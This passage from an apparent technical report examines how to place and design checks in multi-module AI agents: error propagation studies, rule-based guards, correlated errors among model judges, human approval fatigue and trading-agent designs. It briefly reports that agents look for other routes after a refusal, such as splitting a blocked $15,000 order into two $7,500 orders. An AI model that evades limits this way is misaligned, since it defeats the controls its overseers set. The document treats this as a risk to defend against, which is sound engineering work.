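The harm from blocking an action depends on what happens next. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want every block to specify the missing fact, so that the agent can ask for it, check once more or hand the case to a person. An XYZ order blocked for an unknown lock-up date might then go ahead a few minutes later, once somebody has found the date, though it would need a new price.

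## Where in the chain to put a checkpoint

A builder can check the research report before the decision module reads it, check the order before the action module sends it, or do both. But every check takes time and blocks some sound orders.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) argues for checking early, before later modules turn a number into prose. In its experiment, planted errors survived in 60.7 percent of cases without checks, 58.4 percent with a check at the end and 16.2 percent with a check at every handoff. The end-to-end argument, an older principle from computer networking, gives priority to the last check. The experiment conflicts with this principle less than it seems to, because its end check could not change anything.

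### One wrong figure in a chain of four modules

Singh and Pawar built a chain that writes reports on companies' finances. A researcher module, the only one with access to the official filings, extracts figures from them. An analyst then computes changes and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent.

They ran the chain on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a public test set with known answers. Right after the research step, a script altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in total. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

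The paper illustrates the effect with Boeing's cost of goods sold. (The example is probably invented, since its error of 13 percent is smaller than any the script should have made.)

1. The researcher's report gives $71.2 billion. The correct figure is $63.1 billion.
2. The analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3 percent in a year.
3. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and puts them down to supply chains.
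4. The reviewer finds no contradiction and approves the report.

A rise of 8.3 percent to $71.2 billion implies costs of $65.7 billion the year before, so the writer explained a rise when the correct figure would have shown a fall of about 4 percent.

A GPT-4o judge without access to the filings flagged 72.0 percent of the planted errors in the researcher's text, 60.4 percent in the analyst's, 53.2 percent in the writer's and 50.9 percent in the final report. The detection rate of a program that compared numbers with reference values fell from 91.9 to 67.1 percent. Both rates dropped most at the first handoff.

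Replacing GPT-4o, an old model, with a better one solves only part of the problem. When Singh and Pawar tried other models on the researcher's text, the best was Qwen3.5-397B, which flagged 87.0 percent. Without the filings, a model can judge only whether a number is plausible. The four models in this test caught 71 to 98 percent of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86 percent of the altered dollar amounts, which more often looked reasonable.

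### Errors that drop out of the text

The detection rate may also fall because modules leave numbers out when they summarise, and a judge can't flag a number that is no longer there. Singh and Pawar later ran the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and counted how often the planted number was still in the text. Without any checks, the number was still there 96.8 percent of the time after the research step, but only 60.7 percent of the time in the final report.

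The drop from 72.0 to 50.9 percent doesn't prove that errors become harder to spot, because some of the wrong numbers may have disappeared from the text. If the first chain lost numbers at the same rate as the second, and the judge flagged only numbers still in the text, then it caught 74 percent of the remaining errors at the start (72.0 divided by 96.8) and 84 percent at the end (50.9 divided by 60.7). This comparison is rough, because different models ran the two chains and the judge may also have flagged conclusions drawn from a missing number.

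A planted number can still make a report wrong after the number itself drops out. The survival rate seems to measure only whether the planted number appears, so a report that omits the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3 percent rise would count as clean even though it is wrong.

### What the early and late checks could do

The comparison of checkpoints used the Gemini chain and the same number-matching code in every position.

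| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Planted errors counted as corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports with no surviving error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But a check at a handoff could send the next module an instruction to use the correct value, whereas the end check could only record the error. Because the end check couldn't change the report, the 2.3-point difference from the unchecked chain is presumably variation between runs. A fair comparison would let the end check stop the report or send it back for repair. An end check with that power might have stopped many errors, since similar matching code in the earlier experiment still flagged 67.1 percent of errors in the final report.

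The handoff checks also had unusually good information. The matching program in the earlier experiment used the known answers, the relevant passages from the filings and the researcher's text from before it was altered. The paper says only that the handoff checks matched against reference values, but they probably used the same material. A real system may have the filings, but it never has a copy of the text from before the mistake.

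The experiment also favoured the first check because all 346 planted errors appeared just before it. The results therefore can't show how useful later checks are against mistakes the analyst or writer makes.

Of the 266 cases the handoff checks flagged, only one involved a correct value. A builder also needs to know what share of sound reports the checks would block, which this figure doesn't show. In 87 of the 266 cases, the wrong number disappeared but the right one never replaced it. For an agent that trades, this is safe only if the next module stops when a number is missing.

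### Why the later checks added so little

The check at the first handoff flagged 75.4 percent of the planted errors, the second 51.7 percent and the third 10.7 percent. Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that each one missed:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

By this formula, at least one check should flag 89 percent of the errors. The measured share was 76.9 percent, barely more than the first check flagged alone. The first check flagged 261 errors and missed 85. By the formula, the later checks should have caught about 48 of those 85, but they caught 5.

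Multiplying the rates assumes that the checks miss errors independently, the same assumption that often fails when errors compound along a chain. These checks shared their code and probably their reference values. If the first check couldn't match a number because of how its units were written, the others probably couldn't either.

Singh and Pawar compare the predicted 10.6 percent with the 16.2 percent of errors that survived, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is. The checks missed 80 of these planted numbers, but only 56 remained in the final reports, so at least 24 must have dropped out without any check flagging them.

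The third check flagged 10.7 percent of all 346 errors, but only 24.6 percent of the planted numbers were still in the text by then, and it may have flagged over 40 percent of those. Its low rate therefore doesn't show that prose is almost impossible to check. A builder who adds a later check should give it a different source or have it look for a different kind of mistake.

### The end-to-end argument

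*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how to copy a file safely from one computer to another when the disk, memory, software or network can damage it. The receiving computer saves the file, reads it back from its own disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on the contents. If this differs from the original's checksum, the program sends the file again. The comparison catches damage from any stage, including stages that nobody thought to check.

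"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked data on every hop between its gateway computers. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable, but one gateway sometimes swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no check applied. This happened only about once per million bytes, but over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files, whose owners had to compare them with old listings by hand.

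The XYZ trade has the same kind of gap. A check on the research report can correctly confirm a price of $20.00, and the decision module can still write an order for 5,000 XYZ instead of 500. Only a check on the order would catch the error.

Saltzer and colleagues still see early checks as a way to save work. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 500 messages arrives complete less than 1 percent of the time, and resending the whole file after each failure would take far too long. Checking each message along the way makes the transfer practical. These early checks don't have to be perfect, because the final check determines whether the copy is good.

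For this to work in an agent, the final check needs access to the original sources and the ability to stop the action, because a program can resend a file but can't take back a payment. Singh and Pawar's reviewer had no access to the filings, and their end check could not intervene, so their result is compatible with the end-to-end argument. Early checks are essential when the chain discards its sources, and less so when the final check still has access to them.

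An agent's final check is also harder to write than a checksum comparison. The modules change the material on purpose, so the check has to repeat the calculation. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that existing detectors, which treat all claims alike, miss 43 percent of the computational errors in financial answers that take arithmetic to find. For the XYZ order, a commit guard could fetch the price at the moment of purchase, divide $10,000 by it and compare the result with the order. Code can't recalculate "the outlook is positive", so the best time to check that judgement is while the research module still has the articles.

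### Which modules to check first

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) inserted faults into each module of more than 100 workflows and measured the damage. Faults in the last module did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least because later modules often corrected them. Modules that combined many inputs were also more vulnerable.

When the budget is limited, Ro and colleagues check the last module, then the first, and then the middle modules with the most inputs. This gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks on the same budget. Their workflows answered questions and solved maths and programming problems, mostly with a small model. The best places to check could differ in a trading agent, because a middle module may set the order size and the action module lacks the information to correct it.

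### Checks written for each subtask

A builder who checks every handoff still has to decide what each check should look for. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system in which the planner, the module that divides up the task, also writes the checks for each subtask. Each check is either a short Python program or instructions for a language model. If an output fails any check, the module that produced it receives the reason and tries again. After three failed attempts, the planner makes a new plan.

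The table compares VERIMAP with a system that has no checks and with one that asks a language model whether each output follows its instructions. In all three, GPT-4.1 did the planning and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did the work.

| Accuracy on | No checks | General checks | VERIMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about several news articles | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Short programs | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
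| Hard programs | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School maths | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiad maths | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

Some of the improvement only recovered accuracy lost by splitting the task. GPT-4.1 working alone with the same tools scored 91.8 percent on school maths and 40.8 percent on Olympiad maths, almost as high as VERIMAP's scores. The choice of planner also matters. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VERIMAP answered 64.6 percent of the news questions correctly, compared with 79.0 percent for general checks.

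Xu and colleagues also ran a version that passed on outputs that had failed a check, without retrying or replanning. It scored about 9 points lower on both hard programming tasks and Olympiad maths. Being able to repair failed outputs therefore made a substantial difference even though the checks stayed in the same places, which supports the objection to Singh and Pawar's comparison.

One Olympiad problem shows how a later check can catch an earlier mistake. The task was to find a value of x for which no value of a second unknown solves a certain equation. A module proposed 2 and −2, but −2 always solves the equation. At the next step, the general check, which received only the previous result, accepted −2, while VERIMAP's check, which had information from the original equation, rejected it.

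Passing the checks was still weak evidence that an answer was right on the hardest problems. On Olympiad maths, VERIMAP's checks passed a wrong answer in 55.4 percent of tasks and rejected a right one in 1.0 percent. If these are shares of all tasks, as the totals suggest, more than half of the answers that passed were wrong. On short programs, the checks passed a wrong answer in 2.1 percent of tasks and rejected a right one in 18.6 percent. A builder therefore needs to measure both error rates to judge whether a checkpoint is worthwhile.

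### Calculating what a checkpoint is worth

A checkpoint is worth the losses it avoids, minus the cost of its false blocks and the cost of running it. Per task, that is

e × d × L − (1 − e) × f × B − c

Here e is the probability that a harmful error reaches the checkpoint, d is the share of those errors that the checkpoint catches, and L is the loss from an error that gets through. f is the false-block rate, B is the loss from each false block, and c is the cost of running the check.

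If the system has a fixed budget of tokens, c includes the work it could otherwise have done with the tokens used for checking. In the mathematical model of *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), checking and retrying at a handoff helps if the module then fails no more often than it would have if it had used those tokens on the task itself.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) makes a similar calculation for customer-service agents. The final check cost less than one cent per task. In retail tasks it rejected 61 percent of the wrong results and 17 percent of the right ones. In a small airline test it rejected 61 percent of the wrong results and 41 percent of the right ones. The paper's formula counts a right result as a success even if the check withholds it, so it leaves out the harm from false blocks.

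Counting the harm from false blocks makes the check look less attractive. If 5 percent of tasks go wrong, the retail check is worth running only when an error does at least five times as much harm as a false block, or about thirteen times as much with the airline figures. The check also ran after the agent had finished, when refunds and cancellations might already have gone through, so L should include only the harm that a rejection could still prevent.

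Now suppose that the fund prepares 1,000 orders. The research report is wrong in 40 of them, and the decision module makes a mistake of its own in another 10. Each wrong order loses $1,000, each false block costs $20 and each check costs 5 cents. (All of these numbers are invented.)

The early check compares the reported price with a second source. It catches 75 percent of the research errors and blocks 2 percent of the sound orders. The final check recalculates the order from the live price and the fund's rules. It catches 80 percent of both kinds of error and blocks 5 percent of the sound orders that reach it.

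| Checkpoints | Wrong orders stopped | Losses avoided | Cost of false blocks | Cost of checks | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | 30 | $30,000 | $380 | $50 | $29,570 |
| Final only | 40 | $40,000 | $950 | $50 | $39,000 |
| Both, missing errors independently | 46 | $46,000 | $1,311 | $98 | $44,591 |
| Both, where the final check catches everything the early one does | 40 | $40,000 | $1,311 | $98 | $38,591 |

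If the builder can afford only one checkpoint, the final one is better here because it covers both modules. Adding the early check gains about $5,600 if the two checks miss errors independently, but loses about $400 if it stops nothing that the final check would have missed. Even then, it could pay for itself by saving later work, as Saltzer and colleagues argue. It stops 30 wrong orders early, so it would have to save about $14 of work on each to break even.

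The ranking reverses if the final check has no price source and catches only the decision module's mistakes. It then stops 8 wrong orders, and its net value is $7,000, far less than the early check's. Before comparing positions, a builder should find out what information each check can use, and then calculate what each adds to the checks already in place.

### Spacing checks when the agent can start again

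In a long chain of repeatable steps, the builder also has to decide how often to check. Frequent checks cost more, but with rare checks the agent has more work to repeat after an error. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an approximate rule for the number of steps between checks:

√(c / ε)

c is the compute a check uses, measured in model calls, and ε is the probability of an error at each step. The rule assumes that the check is perfect, that errors are independent and rare, and that the agent can return to the last point that passed a check.

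Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of sixteen arithmetic steps. The model made an error in about 4.9 percent of steps, and 51 of 100 unchecked chains were correct. A check took the equivalent of 0.874 model calls, so the formula gives √(0.874 / 0.049), or about 4 steps. Checking every four steps took the fewest model calls of the tested policies that met the reliability target. It failed on 1 of 100 chains and took the equivalent of 25 model calls per chain, compared with 16 without checks. The check had a shortcut for calculating the correct result of several steps at once, which most real tasks don't offer.

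The fund can repeat its research and calculations, so it can space the checks on that work according to cost. Ro and colleagues also save time by letting later modules start while a check is still running, then discarding those modules' work if the check fails. The action module, however, has to wait for the final check to pass before it signs.

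## What can do the checking: rules, other models and people

Ordinary code, a second language model or a person can check a module's output. Many agent systems already have a module that reviews results, but records of their runs show that these reviews are often shallow.

### Missing and shallow checks

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of runs from seven open-source systems that write programs, solve maths problems or do general tasks. Six experts studied about 150 records and listed 14 kinds of failure, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Three annotators labelled the same runs separately and reached an agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

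Verification problems make up 23.5 percent of all failures. The system ended the task too early in 6.2 percent of failures, a check was missing or incomplete in 8.2 percent, and the check itself was wrong in 9.1 percent. One run can contain several failures, so these percentages don't show how many runs lacked a check.

Many reviewing modules checked only whether a program compiled or still contained "to do" comments, despite being prompted to review it thoroughly. ChatDev, which imitates a software company, produced a chess program that passed review despite having runtime bugs, because no module had tested it against the rules of chess.

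Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, which succeeded on 25.0 percent of 32 programming tasks. Clearer roles raised its success rate to 34.4 percent. Repeating the work until a senior module confirmed that every review comment had been dealt with raised it from 25.0 to 40.6 percent, or five more working programs. In a maths system using GPT-4, adding verification steps to the prompt raised accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, but adding a separate verifier module made no significant difference.

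Most of these runs used GPT-4o or models of similar age, but newer models have the same problem. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate faults and found incorrect verification in 66 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14 percent of its successful ones. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a run that ends with a wrong answer has passed whatever check it had.

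### Rules and code

Code can check anything it can read as a field or look up, such as an amount, a recipient or the time of a price. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such checks as rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning the user's son, but the agent may know several people called Bob. A transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient is not a verified family member, the response is to ask the user. Other possible responses are to stop, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider.

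Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code 422 times. Their rules flagged 333 of those attempts. In two of the 25 risk categories, the code turned out not to contain the flaw, and without those categories the rules flagged 91 percent. The researchers inspected the flagged code and judged 58 cases harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test doesn't show how the rules would handle a risk that nobody had described.

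Each check took one to three milliseconds, while the agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds. False blocks were a bigger drawback than the computing time. In a test with simulated household robots, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

Rules can also apply after a tool call. *ToolGate* (2026) gives every tool a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which the result must meet before later steps can rely on it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) applies the same idea to calls to a language model, and compares the conditions each call needs with the ones the code enforces. For the fund's purchase of XYZ, the needed conditions might be:

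- **Before the call:** the trading contract is on an approved list, the order states its unit, the price is less than 30 seconds old, and the cost plus the fund's existing XYZ position is at most $10,000.
- **After the call:** the wallet holds the expected number of additional XYZ, and its dollar balance has fallen by no more than the approved cost.

The unit matters because a field containing only "500" could mean 500 tokens or $500. The limit has to count the existing position, or five $9,000 orders would each pass.

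The most reliable restriction is to leave out a capability. If the action module has no tool for sending money to an arbitrary address, a faulty report can't make it do so.

Rules are weak where they depend on interpretation. A user may want a rule such as "never spend money", but enforcing it requires knowing which tools spend money. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 sort 120 tools by their consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules based on the model's labels, 14 percent of the tools that should have been blocked got through, and 4 percent of the others were blocked by mistake. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share that got through to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. A trading agent has few enough tools for a person to label them by hand.

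Having a model write the rules causes similar problems. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write them, its rules caught 87 percent of the risky code, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples. One of o1's rules for household robots banned all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering plants.

### A second model

A second model can make judgments that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a week of news supports "the outlook is positive". This requires at least one more model call, and the verdict can vary between runs.

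The errors a checking model can catch depend first on the information it receives. A model that receives only the research report can check whether the figures are consistent and plausible, but not whether they are true. The reviewer that had no access to company filings had the same limitation. A report that gives the price of XYZ as $2.00 reads the same whether the true price is $2.00 or $20.00.

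*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in which the later modules of a forecasting chain produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

Even with the sources, a second model is not an independent check, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Let m be the share of errors that each of two checkers misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Both checkers miss an error with probability

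m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 25 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss 6.25 percent of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 15.6 percent. The second checker then catches only about three eighths of the errors that the first one missed, while an independent checker would catch three quarters.

### How far models share their errors

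*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models judging the same items. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in total. A standard formula converts a correlation into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

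Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding judges hardly helps, because at that correlation no number of judges can be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Majority votes are less reliable for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

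Choosing a checker from another developer is of limited help, because it may still make the same errors as the worker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so replacing both the worker and the checker with better models may reduce errors but leave a larger share of the remaining ones undetected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't remove shared errors, although model family made a clear difference on one of its datasets.

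Asking the same model several times is weaker still. Suppose a checker always accepts 20 percent of the wrong orders, because it makes the same mistake that produced them, and has a 6.25 percent chance of accepting each of the others on each check. A single check misses 25 percent of all wrong orders. Requiring two checks to pass reduces this to 20.3 percent, and further checks cannot bring it below 20 percent.

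*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore recommends testing a checker on mistakes that the working model makes, because a checker can do very well on randomly inserted errors and still accept the ones that model typically produces. *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses a similar test to find out whether models favour their own mistakes. Each model judges wrong answers from itself and every other model, without being told which model wrote them. A builder could run the same kind of test with past orders that turned out to be wrong.

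The test should also include sound orders, because a checker can reject those as well as accept faulty ones. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), the small model Mistral-7B accepted about 71 percent of wrong results, while Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the right ones.

Letting models discuss the answer can also remove useful disagreement. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them separately. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a forecasting case in which criticism from other modules suppressed one module's correct minority view. A reviewer should therefore give its verdict before it sees any other reviewer's.

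### A person

A person may have information that the code and the models lack, such as that the fund's owner wants to stop buying XYZ. But an approval prompt often leaves out facts the person needs to decide.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks for permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, so nothing in the permission prompt shows that the file contains forbidden data.

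Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. The volunteers used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
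| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. The unsafe requests came from simulated attacks, but an agent that picks the wrong file by mistake would produce the same prompt.

Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues let the program that collects the evidence block actions itself, including actions with missing evidence. Unsafe actions by one agent fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but the result suggests that code should enforce a limit itself if it can already detect the violation.

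People also approve actions that a checker has correctly flagged. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved 40.3 percent of those seven. In another group, a model handled eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task, and this group approved 46.1 percent of the seven.

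A third group wrote standing rules in advance, but they chose "ask me" for 81 percent of the rules and then approved 66.8 percent of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since some people may have wanted the lounge pass. But a purchase outside a fund's mandate is a breach even if the person who approved it wanted it.

### Fatigue and habit

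Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over seven months as they reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. When the reviews are sorted by experience, the rise is larger, from 27.9 percent in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last, and comments on specific lines of code fall by 22 percent. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

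The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure code quality. The reviewers who began approving more also tended to comment less, which looks more like habit. Rotating reviewers would help in either case, as would having a second person check long runs of approvals.

Time pressure probably makes this worse, but the evidence is indirect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a system shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt didn't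 make the command's effect clear.

At 33 seconds per decision, approving 1,000 orders would take a person more than nine hours. If a fund requires approval for every order, the person responsible will probably start clicking "approve" without reading.

### Combining the three

Each kind of error should go to the cheapest checker that has the information to catch it. For the XYZ trade, the division could look like this:

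| Problem | Checker | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An order for 5,000 XYZ in place of 500 | Code | Live price, current position and the 5 percent rule |
| A price that is 50 minutes old | Code | The time at which the harness read it |
| No lock-up date in the report | Code | A required field that can record a failed search |
| "Momentum" that may come from a single trader | Second model | The original trading data and articles |
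| A first purchase through an unfamiliar trading contract | Person | The contract's history, the fund's total exposure and whether the purchase can be undone |

Code checks should run first because they take milliseconds and because neither a model nor a person should be able to overrule them on a hard limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to finish the task after a refusal, so the limits also have to apply to later attempts. For example, an agent that can't buy $15,000 of XYZ in one order may try two orders of $7,500.

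If every checker can refuse an order, false refusals accumulate. Three independent checkers that each refuse 5 percent of sound orders together refuse about 14 percent of them (1 − 0.95³). One remedy is to send the second model's objections to a person, who can let the order through.

That remedy takes a person's time and lets more wrong orders through. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders are wrong, and a second model flags 15 of them along with 49 of the 980 sound ones. If every flagged order is refused, 5 wrong orders go through and the fund loses 49 sound ones. Suppose instead that a person reviews the 64 flagged orders and makes mistakes at the rates Hossain and colleagues measured for their best prompt. The review takes about 35 minutes. The person approves 42 of the 49 sound orders but also 3 or 4 of the 15 wrong ones, so 8 or 9 wrong orders go through in total.

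In this example, the person's review is worthwhile only if a wrong order costs less than about twelve times as much as a false block, before counting the person's time. Above that ratio, it is better to let the refusal stand and have the research module prepare a new order. A person is more useful for the few large or unusual orders that no rule covers, where half an hour of reading is worth spending and the person can ask for more evidence.

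### Undoing an action when the check comes too late

Some errors become apparent only after the system has acted, for example when a second exchange publishes a corrected price. The system may then be able to compensate by taking a new action that offsets the first.

Programmers have a standard design for this called a saga. Zheng and colleagues mention sagas as an existing way to handle compensation. A saga divides a task into steps and prepares an offsetting action for each. For the XYZ purchase, it might work like this:

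1. The system reserves $10,000 in the fund's accounts. The offsetting action is to release the money.
2. It buys the tokens. The offsetting action is to sell the surplus.
3. It reports the new position to the other modules. The offsetting action is to send a correction and recheck any orders based on the wrong position.

If an error appears after the third step, the system works backwards through the offsetting actions. It starts with the report, so that other modules stop using the wrong position, and then moves to the sale. Steps that can't be offset belong at the end, after all the checks that could still stop the task. If the other side allows it, a delay before the final step gives slower checks time to finish.

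Selling the surplus doesn't fully undo the error. Suppose the fund has bought 4,500 XYZ too many, the price has fallen by 3 percent from $20.00 and each trade costs 0.3 percent in fees. The fund loses about $3,200 on the surplus, and selling that many tokens may push the price down further. An estimate of a checkpoint's value should include this loss, because an error that the fund can partly reverse costs less than one it can't.

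The offsetting sale needs checks of its own. Code should calculate the sale's size from the wallet's actual balance and the approved position, because the report that caused the error may also give the wrong number of tokens. The sale also needs an idempotency key, so that a repeated request doesn't sell another 4,500 tokens. If the wallet's balance is unknown, the system should stop and call a person.

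## Trading agents: from analyst report to market order

Share trading suits an agent built from modules because it divides naturally into research, a decision and an order. The best-known design is TradingAgents, a research system that imitates the staff of a trading firm. It uses language models to decide whether to buy, sell or hold a share (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *TradingAgents*, 2024).

Four analyst agents work at the same time on company accounts, social media, news and price patterns. Two researcher agents then argue for and against buying, and a facilitator records which view prevailed. A trader turns this into a decision, three risk managers with different attitudes to risk debate it, and a fund manager approves the final version. One decision takes 11 language model calls and more than 20 tool calls.

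The designers compare long conversations between models to a game of telephone because handoffs lose information. Their modules therefore write structured reports to a shared record that later modules can consult.

| Handoff | What passes on | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Data services to analysts | Prices, accounts, news, sentiment scores | Nothing |
| Analysts to researchers | Four reports | One model argues for buying and one against, both using the same reports |
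| Researchers to trader | The view that prevailed | A facilitator model picks the stronger case |
| Trader to risk managers | A decision and its reasons | Three models debate it |
| Risk managers to fund manager | Their discussion | One model approves or adjusts the decision |
| Fund manager to market | "Buy", "sell" or "hold" | Nothing |

From the second handoff on, every check is a model reading what earlier models wrote. According to the paper, the risk managers should compare the decision with current market conditions, but in its published example they rely on the analysts' reports.

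### One decision to buy Apple

That example is a log of a decision about Apple shares on 19 November 2024. The decision was "Buy", but three of the facts behind it changed or lost their context along the way.

The social-media analyst searched six Reddit forums and found no significant posts about Apple. It noted that this could mean a quiet week or a gap in the data. A gap is much more likely for a company as widely discussed as Apple. The analyst's other source was a commercial sentiment score based on 34 items over two weeks, and the highest daily score came from two items. Its report kept the warning about Reddit but left out the daily counts. At the end of the chain, the fund manager wrote that positive sentiment "indicates strong investor confidence" in Apple's long-term prospects, without mentioning the Reddit warning or how few items the score was based on.

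The fund manager's first reason for buying was Apple's "consistent earnings growth", but the accounts analyst had reported that quarterly earnings per share were 34 percent lower than a year earlier. A one-off tax charge caused that fall, so an investor could reasonably have disregarded it. However, neither debate mentioned the fall or the charge.

The risk managers also argued about whether Apple was "overbought", meaning that its price had risen too far too fast. They relied on two indicators, the RSI and the CCI, which traders usually calculate from about 14 days of prices. The log's prices start on 4 November. On 5 November the RSI was 100, its maximum, and the CCI was 66.67. With only two days of prices, the standard formulas give these values after any rise, however small, so the software had apparently started its calculation on 4 November. The analyst presented the RSI of 100 as a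 sign of a strong rise. Later, the aggressive risk manager treated the overbought readings as momentum and the cautious risk manager treated them as a warning, but neither questioned the calculation.

Code could have caught all three problems by requiring a minimum number of sentiment items and days of prices, and by comparing the claim about earnings with the reported figure. The final decision also omits the number of shares and the price, and it recommends stop-loss orders without setting a level. One log can't show how often such problems happen, and buying may still have been the right decision.

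Xiao and colleagues report returns of 23 to 27 percent on three stocks in a backtest (a simulation on past prices) covering the first quarter of 2024. They didn't insert errors into the analyst reports, so the backtest doesn't show what happens when one of those reports is wrong.

### What fifteen designs leave out

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, found similar gaps throughout the field. They started with 127 papers and selected the 15 that described a trading agent in enough detail to assess. Two people then rated each design against a checklist.

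None of the 15 papers describes an agent that both tracks where its information came from and confirms it with a second source before acting. Seven designs received no credit for protecting their sources. Six received partial credit for methods such as debate, voting or ranking, which can filter out noise but may let through a plausible false report that every module has read. The other two received partial credit for using curated or simulated data.

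Nor does any paper describe a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model. These ratings are based only on what the papers describe, so a running system could have controls that its paper leaves out.

Wang and Saxena therefore also examined the code of the seven designs whose code is public. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a report field that the model fills in, and it has no effect unless another program reads it and places the order. FinAgent's code includes a trading strategy with a stop-loss, but the main program never calls it. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk module and a stop-loss, but its code contains neither.

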